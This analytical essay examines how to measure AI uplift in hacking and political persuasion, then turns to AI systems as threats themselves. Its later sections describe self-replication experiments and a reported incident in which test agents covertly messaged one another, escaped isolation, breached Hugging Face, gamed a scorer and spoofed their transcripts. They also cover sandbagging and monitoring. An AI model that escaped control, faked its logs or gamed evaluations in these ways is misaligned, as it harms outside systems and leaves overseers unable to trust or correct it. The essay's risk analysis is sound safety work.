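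Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to shorten the time defenders have. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A patch can be such a clue, because it shows which code was wrong. Suppose users take 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to build an exploit from it. Users are then exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, and users would have to install the patch within 11 days to keep it at 10.

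The 2026 evidence supports large uplift to defenders in finding flaws, but much less in getting fixes onto people's machines. The net effect on harm is unknown and likely to vary a lot between victims, since a browser company can put a team on the problem while a small water utility may not know which software it runs. Criminals who choose targets by cost and return will tend to move towards those with weaker defences, so the least protected could suffer more harm even if average security improves.

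### Testing both sides together

Sperisen and colleagues' call for tests with active defenders would fill part of this gap. A full version would vary AI access on both sides. These success rates are invented, but they continue the same example:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 2% | 0.6% |
| Attackers with AI | 3% | 1% |

Existing trials at best resemble the left-hand column, where defenders don't have AI, and most have no active defenders. In that column, AI adds one percentage point to the attackers' success rate. Against defenders with AI, it adds only 0.4 points. When both sides adopt AI, the rate falls from 2% to 1%.

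Even this experiment would not measure the tripling of attempts, which produces $1.5 million of harm despite the lower success rate. Evidence about the number of attempts has to come from observing real criminals. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI-generated code in samples of malicious software, following discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and tracking changes in who fraud operations hire.

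## Does uplift fit persuasion and influence operations?

In the biology and hacking trials, the volunteers played the attackers. In most persuasion experiments, they are the audience. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a policy, have an AI argue for one side, and then ask again. The main result is

$$\text{effect} = \text{average view after talking to the AI} - \text{average view after the comparison}$$

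To estimate uplift from this effect, we have to ask what a propagandist who might use the AI would have done without it.

The effect also isn't necessarily harmful. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarisation and that the reduction lasted at least a month. A 10-point shift in opinion may be good, bad or neither, depending on the subject and on whether the arguments were true, so the harm per success, $H$, in the risk formula could be negative. Persuasion experiments therefore measure a general ability, and are little help in estimating risk until someone specifies a use.

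Most of the experiments record opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and average shifts on this scale are easy to misread. An average shift of 3 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, say from 60 to 63, which might not change any votes, or that 3 people in 100 went from total opposition to total support.

### What the AI is compared with

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy before and after a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

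The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much AI's advantage depends on the comparison.

| AI compared with | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| A chat about a non-political topic | about 13 |
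| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The AI's behavior changes only in the last row. Across the other rows, its measured advantage falls from 13 points to about 4, almost entirely because it is compared with a stronger baseline.

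The relevant row for a propagandist is the one that matches what they would use without AI. A group with no human persuaders gains 13 points per conversation, while one that already employs champion debaters gains 4 or 5. As with novices and experts who use the same hacking agent, the weakest operators gain most simply because they start with less.

None of these rows shows how much better a human persuader becomes with AI, because the AI took the person's place and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human conversations. The coaching comes closest to a human uplift study. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written instead. Their effect rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5). No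 comparison group practised for the same time without the tool, so even that increase may not be due to AI. AI seems to add much more as a replacement for a persuader than as a coach.

Much of the AI's advantage comes from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its advantage disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how much opinions moved, more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. This is good evidence that volume matters, but the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of the three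 changes removed the advantage.

The uplift from conversational AI can also be measured against static text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. A propagandist who can already generate articles with AI would therefore gain only about 3 points by switching to conversation.

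Argyle (2025) found even less difference. Neither conversation nor tailoring to the reader was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The two results may be compatible, because a conversation has room for many more claims than 200 words do, and a study whose conversations contained fewer facts would find less benefit from conversation.

Campaign ads are easier for AI to beat because they persuade few people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of ads on vote choice at less than one percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign ads, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

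### Whether the shift lasts and changes behaviour

A laboratory assessor can see whether a virus sample exists, and the sample will still exist the next day, but changes in opinion fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

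If an effect shrank by 60% every month, almost none of it would be left after ten months. Part of the effect therefore seems to fade quickly and the rest much more slowly, although this inference combines two studies that used different models and issues. After the delay, AI's lead over humans also shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, while the ratio of the two effects rose from 1.8 to nearly 5. The later ratio means very little because its denominator, the human effect, is close to zero.

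In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. But the decision cost participants at most £1, and typing to strangers may remove much of what makes canvassers effective in person. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

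Opinions are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that work also found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change minds best are less effective at prompting action. A developer that ranked its models by how far they shift opinions could therefore misjudge which are dangerous.

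### Who agreed to listen

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and researchers usually paid them. The AI therefore had a quarter of an hour of each person's attention, which a real campaign has to work to get.

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues, which Vargiu and Nai review, came closest to a real political contest. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points, and about a third of that remained a month later. Effects were considerably larger in Canada and Poland, where candidate ratings moved by about 10 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*

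Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That knowledge probably reduced the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the conversation reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues studied, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A simple label had little effect. The experiments may therefore overstate real-world persuasion because participants paid attention, but may also understate it because many knew the AI would try to persuade them.

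*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) removed both of these features. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

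Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's views vary. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large on the first measure and 21 times as large on the second. The open conversation came last, so its effect presumably had little time to fade.

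This is the best evidence that survey experiments exaggerate a chatbot's effect in ordinary use, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also conclude that they do. It is less clear evidence that covert persuasion is weak when it happens. If a policy came up in the conversations of only one person in ten, and those people shifted by 10 points, the average shift across the group would be 1 point. That average is the right figure for predicting such a chatbot's effect on a population that talks mostly about recipes and work emails, but not its effect on people who ask their chatbot about politics all the time.

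### Cheaper content, wider reach and changed opinions

In an influence operation, somebody does get help. A government, company or campaign wants to change what people think, usually without admitting who is behind the message, and uses AI to do more of it. Here the operator has a goal and a baseline, as the attacker did in the biology trials. The trouble is that AI could help at several points, and help at one of them may never reach the end. In simple terms,

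$$\text{people persuaded} = R \times e \times s$$

where $R$ is the number of people the messages reach, $e$ is the share who pay attention and $s$ is the share of those who change their minds. The laboratory studies measure something close to $s$. The volume of content doesn't appear in the formula at all, because it matters only if it raises one of the three factors.

Suppose a propaganda site uses AI to go from 10 articles a day to 100, but the same 5,000 people visit it and read as much as before. This is a kind of volume uplift, but the site's influence hasn't changed. The operator may still save money by dismissing most of the site's writers, and could spend the savings on more effective ways to change opinions.

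OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, published in 2024, fits this pattern. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that none of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads, meaning that none had gained traction with real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed any minds.

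These cases support the claim that making content cheaper to produce doesn't bring it an audience, but they are a biased sample, because OpenAI caught all five operations and those that blend in well are presumably harder to catch. They also date from when models were weaker and operations mostly used them to write posts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations with members of the public, the format that worked best in the experiments. The Breakout Scale also measures only spread, so a low score shows that an operation failed to reach people, not how persuasive its messages would have been with a larger audience.

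In at least one case, unknown researchers ran something like an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated real people on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users invite others to argue against their views. The researchers stopped after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses the AI-written comments that the forum's moderators later released, including how the accounts presented their identities and claimed authority. The analysis is useful for recognising such accounts, but comments alone can't show whether the accounts changed more opinions than human commenters would have. The choice of forum also solved the operator's hardest problem, which is finding people willing to have their views challenged.

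Election campaigns provide better figures on reach because they operate openly. A growing number of campaigns used AI to text voters in the 2026 US midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, and these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting a million voters would mean 17,000 replies and at most 3,400 long conversations.

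Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, which came to at least $187 million, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had produced a late swing towards whoever sent them, one would expect polls to have underestimated the Republicans. This is decent evidence against an enormous effect but almost none against a small one, because polls miss for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point shift the other way. Most of the money also went on advertisements, which campaigns would often have made in similar form without AI.

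Cost is a more sensitive measure of what the operator gains. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, counted both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. A budget of $1 million would then persuade 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That is uplift of 1.3 to 2.1 times for the operator, which could decide a close race. Persuasion is still far from free, even though AI text is cheap, because someone has to pay to reach people. If $80 of the $100 spent per persuaded voter goes on getting attention, free and equally persuasive arguments would only bring the cost down to $80.

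An influence operation also cannot count on its audience to spread its message. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. But the conversations that promoted a conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while those that debunked one had a large effect.

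### When a small effect reaches many people

Reach can also work in the other direction and make a feeble effect important. Take the two effects from the study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla and give each method a million people. A campaign that texts them gets at most 3,400 long conversations, and if each works as well as the open conversation did in the study, about 710 people change their answer:

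$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0034 \times 0.21 \approx 710$$

If the same million people already use a chatbot that covertly argues with them for eight weeks, there is no attention to win, and the study's average of 1 percentage point gives

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10{,}000$$

The method that is 21 times weaker per person persuades 14 times as many people. Both figures are rough, because the study concerned one economic policy, not votes, but only a very large error would change which method persuades more people.

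The operator in the second case would have to be the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who can secretly change its instructions. For everyone else, getting people's attention is still the bottleneck. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that if both sides in a contest have the same AI, the advantage may pass to the company that supplies it, which can decide what positions its models will argue for. A state-backed troll farm and an AI developer could get very different amounts of uplift from the same model.

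### Google's manipulation threshold

OpenAI has no threshold for harmful manipulation, but Google has an exploratory one. Its main elements are a substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, a high-stakes setting and added severe harm. The persuasion experiments provide uneven evidence on these elements.

Leading models probably already substantially change the beliefs of people who talk to them. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. There is also evidence that models change behaviour, but it concerns small sums of money and petitions. The high-stakes evidence comes mainly from the election experiments, which recorded ratings and intentions rather than votes, and nobody has shown severe harm.

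The baseline matters here too, because Google's world without generative AI still has canvassers, advertisements and human propagandists. Most of the 13-point effect in the table wouldn't count as additional if the model replaced someone almost as persuasive, though all of it would if the person it talked to would otherwise have talked to nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion displaces, and point out that much existing political advocacy is itself misleading. They list the extent of this displacement as a question for future research.

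It is also unclear whether the experiments measure manipulation. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process through deception. By this standard, a model that cites true facts about a policy is only persuading. But in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the conditions estimated to be most persuasive. A false statistic looks like a reason, and a listener in a fast-moving chat has little chance to check it. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up didn't increase its effect. Even so, a test that records only how far opinions moved can't separate persuasion from manipulation.

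Finally, the threshold applies to people who interact with the model, which assumes that the model already has their attention. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot with a huge number of regular users, but not for an anonymous social media account. To estimate the added harm, an evaluator would have to combine the laboratory effect with a separate estimate of reach, much as cyber risk models multiply the success rate by the number of attempts.

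### Is persuasion a severe risk?

One argument for treating persuasion as a severe risk is that the ability already exists and is hard to restrict. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose replies from a small downloadable model. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources can therefore get a persuasive model without going through a company that might refuse. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues tested.

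However, the effects fade, most people won't have the conversation, and rivals can use the same tools. If two opposing campaigns reach the same voters with equally persuasive models, their effects should largely cancel out, whereas the effects of two biological attacks would not. Harm to beliefs is also partly reversible. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections undid the false beliefs. This weakens the argument that people persuaded by an AI will resist correction, at least for beliefs they were unsure about to begin with. It doesn't address an AI persuasive enough to stop people from seeking a correction, which nobody has observed. In the same experiments, instructing the model to use accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the false beliefs, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

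Much of the disagreement is really about which kind of persuasion to fear. For mass opinion, the present evidence doesn't support putting persuasion alongside biological weapons, with the exception of covert control over a chatbot that a large part of the population uses. The averages in these studies are a poor guide to a different danger, which is persuading a few people in important positions. An attacker who needs one employee to hand over a password doesn't care about the average employee. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would do so is

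$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

although in practice a few failed attempts might alert the rest. Experiments on policy opinions tell us very little about that 1%. They use strangers with no training to resist and no job to lose, and the request is usually just to reconsider a view.

Google's decision to keep an exploratory threshold therefore seems better than having none. The evidence that would justify strong safeguards is missing, but the experiments that could provide it haven't been run, and a threshold gives a developer some reason to run them. Those experiments should measure whether people who have a reason to refuse take actions that require a sacrifice, both immediately after the conversation and weeks later.

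### Persuasion that nobody directs

The persuasive models described so far all had instructions to argue for something, but many people get political information from chatbots that nobody has told to persuade them. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and around 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The article reports that before the midterms, chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

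*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models' own political leanings influence users. Models explicitly instructed to argue for a side clearly moved people towards it. Without those instructions, the same models had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. In this setting, then, the models had the ability to persuade but not the propensity. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which ordinary political exchanges with chatbots did shift views, so the question isn't settled. Because so many people use chatbots, an effect too small for most experiments to detect could still change many opinions, especially if many models leaned the same way.

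Uplift has no clear meaning when a chatbot influences its users without anyone intending it to, because there is no operator whose ability has grown and no goal against which to count successes. It is still possible to make a comparison, but only between a user who asked the chatbot and the same user if they had used a search engine or asked a friend instead. Disclosure doesn't help much either, because there is no persuasive purpose to disclose.

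The model may also have a purpose of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgments of the people who audit it. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a system and having two groups of auditors look for them, with only one group allowed to discuss the findings with the AI. If the auditors who didn't talk to the AI caught 90% of the faults and those who did caught 70%, persuasion would have lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The experiment would resemble the biology trials, with random assignment and a control group, but the participants would be the safeguard, and a large effect would mean that access to the AI had made them worse at auditing.

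## What replaces uplift when the AI itself is the threat?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Uplift is hard to apply to this case because it compares a person's chance of success with the AI to the same person's chance without it. The only people involved were OpenAI's researchers, who wanted to measure the agents' hacking skill, and the break-in spoiled their measurement. Without the AI, there would have been no attacker whose chance of success could be compared.

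Evaluators had met this problem earlier, when they tried to assess autonomous replication.

### Can a model copy itself?

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat in 2024. Nobody could safely test this directly, so evaluators split it into steps. AISI's benchmark RepliBench, published in 2025, has 20 task families in four groups: getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running.

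Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but the score was the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a 7% success rate per attempt gives a score above 50%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid progress on 11 of the tasks, from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

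A model that passes each of four steps 60% of the time would pass all four only 13% of the time ($0.6^4$). If its success rate on the last step is 10%, the chance of passing all four falls to 2%. AISI also notes that its tasks are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete every step in sequence undetected.

Testing the steps separately can also miss failures between them. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying as one sequence. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a complete model onto it and start the copy. In the runs where it didn't refuse, Qwen3.5-122B, a downloadable Chinese model, gained full control of the server 64% of the time. The largest drop came when it handed the job to a helper agent, which found the model files in only 26% of these runs, and 19% succeeded, meaning that the copy answered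 requests.

| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |

The first column is the better measure of capability. The second is closer to what someone who used these prompts would get, but it doesn't show how often a model would try to replicate without being told to. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures skill at installing a model on a weak server, which is much easier than stealing its own weights from Anthropic.

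In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the US, that copy attacked one in Finland, and the next copy attacked one in India. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped the experiment.

Whether copies would keep spreading depends on how many suitable machines each one can reach. If a copy attacks $k$ machines before someone shuts it down, and succeeds with probability $s$ each time, it leaves $ks$ new copies on average, and the population grows only if $ks > 1$. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the third step of the chain succeeded 6% of the time, so each copy would need to attack at least 17 machines. At a 33% success rate, four would be enough. The test machines all had an easy flaw, no defences and a processor powerful enough to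 run the model, a combination that is presumably much rarer on the internet. So by May 2026 the whole process worked in a laboratory, but nobody had shown that it could sustain itself against people trying to stop it.

By then, replication no longer triggered stricter safeguards at OpenAI or at Anthropic, which had dropped it from its thresholds entirely in February 2026.

Air and colleagues distinguish someone deliberately releasing a self-copying agent from an agent copying itself on its own initiative. In the first case a human attacker gets help, so uplift still applies. In the second we also need to know whether the model would try to copy itself, and their experiment can't show this because they prompted the model to do it. They cite earlier work in which over half of the models tested attempted to copy themselves under operational pressure, and other work in which models sometimes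 made the attempt when told they would be replaced.

### What happened at Hugging Face

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It placed the agents in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

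The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and then used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, using login details that other people had accidentally exposed online and further flaws they found. They also downloaded private code.

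The unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solvable one:

$$\frac{93/198}{7/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions.

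OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were trying to get the test solutions, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI had never built that check, so submitting the generated answers would have worked. METR's explanation seems more convincing to me, because its investigators read the agents' reasoning and agents who could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them.

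Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that the prototype's attempts to probe its surroundings became more frequent during a part of its training in which they sometimes earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set one, so the agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time.

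OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first left one another notes in May. In late June a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the package service this way, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the immediate problems and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents had built a new message board by the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face knew at that point that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it.

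OpenAI then shut down the evaluation, stopped all training and use of the prototype, and locked away its weights. It restricted network access across its research systems and now requires high-risk code to run in stronger isolation, with several independent layers of protection. It is extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It is also adding training against unauthorised actions and will test the alignment of models it uses only internally.

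### Propensity, access and the argument for safety

Apart from locking away the prototype, none of these changes makes a model less capable. They limit what it can reach, make it less likely to try something harmful or make it easier to stop. For a misaligned model, a rough counterpart of the marginal-risk formula would be

$$\text{expected harm} = n \times q \times p \times H$$

where $n$ is the number of runs in which the model has the access it would need, $q$ is its propensity to attempt the harmful act, $p$ is the chance that an attempt gets past the defences and $H$ is the harm if it does. In the formula for human misuse, $N$ was the number of people who attempt an attack. Here $nq$ takes its place, so propensity does the work that human intent did before.

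The incident shows how hard $q$ is to estimate. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 3.5% joined the attack. But among the 1,200 that used the message board, 58% did. Agents recruited one another, so a test of properly isolated agents would have found a much lower propensity than they showed in the incident.

Propensity also depends on the setup. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The drop is encouraging, but a 100-fold reduction from 3.5% would still leave 350 attempts in a million equally tempting runs.

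Testing alone cannot easily rule out rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs could still plausibly misbehave in as many as 0.3% of runs, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. Over a million similar runs, that rate would produce about 3,000 attempts at harm. A developer that wants to show that harm is unlikely therefore also needs evidence about capability, access and defences.

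Google and Anthropic both combine these kinds of evidence, in somewhat different ways. Google's stealth threshold starts with situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's own setting, and stealth, the ability to get round basic oversight. Once a model might have enough of both to undermine human control, Google periodically assesses the risk, and may consider the model's propensities, its capabilities and Google's defences. Google can accept the risk if its defences are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm.

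Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on access as well as ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals independently. Anthropic is concerned that such systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about its own safety.

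A model can reach Anthropic's threshold without any sign of bad propensities, because the threshold is defined by what the model could do "if directed toward this goal". Propensity matters at the next stage, when the developer has to make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may rest mostly on the model's limited ability. As models improve, Anthropic expects the argument to need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, tests showing that the model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't guarantee it.

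I think this order is sensible because ability and access are easier to check than propensity, and a developer that waited for evidence of bad intentions before taking precautions could easily wait too long.

Neither threshold clearly covers what happened at OpenAI, though. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but did not obviously raise the odds of a global catastrophe, so it falls well short of the sabotage that concerns Anthropic. Google's stealth threshold is lower, and a model that behaved like OpenAI's prototype would very likely reach it. But Google requires a finding of acceptable risk only before external deployment and "high-risk" internal deployment, not before further development. The prototype broke out during a test, which a company could reasonably classify as development rather than deployment.

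### When a model recognises a test

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of runs:

$$q_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 0.9) \times 1\% = 0.1\%$$

More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong number.

Capability tests have a similar problem, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In its 2025 report, AISI says that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and that when told to, they can do badly on dangerous tasks without doing worse on harmless ones. It had not found any model sandbagging without being told to. However, its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because honest mistakes look much like deliberate ones. Anthropic says it can't guarantee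 that it will always be able to make a strong safety argument, partly because models are getting better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly recognised that they were being evaluated, since much of their effort went into fooling the scorer. Without a score to raise, they would have had little reason to attack. So a test can also overstate how dangerous a model would be in ordinary use, and OpenAI stresses that the conditions were unlike those of its products. But the 100-fold improvement under product conditions also comes from a test, and a model that recognised that test might have behaved unusually well or unusually badly.

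The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained successful small-scale "spoofing", in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Either way, a safety argument that relies on transcripts now needs separate evidence that they are accurate.

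### Can the older concept be saved?

One defence of uplift is that we can still compare the expected harm if a company deploys the model with the expected harm if it doesn't. The difference is the model's marginal risk, whether a human or the AI itself causes the harm. Anterola and colleagues use this method for misuse, which they define as an AI helping a human to cause harm, but the method doesn't require a human attacker.

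Comparing AI agents with the people they replace is sometimes informative. Suppose a company has 1,000 system administrators, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing serious sabotage in a given year, so it expects 0.1 incidents a year. If AI agents take over the work and the expected number rises to 0.3, the agents add only 0.2, because the administrators already accounted for 0.1. However, two workforces with the same expected number of incidents can have very different worst cases. A thousand administrators are unlikely to sabotage their employer in the same week, whereas a thousand copies of one model share the same flaws and, as at OpenAI, may encourage one another.

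Under this defence, uplift can no longer be measured by experiment, because researchers can randomly assign people but not whole worlds with and without the AI. Someone has to estimate $q$ and $p$ first, and subtracting the baseline doesn't help with that. When the AI isn't replacing anyone, the baseline is roughly zero, so there is little to subtract. The comparison should also be between running the model and not running it, rather than between deploying it and not deploying it, since OpenAI's prototype did its damage without being deployed.

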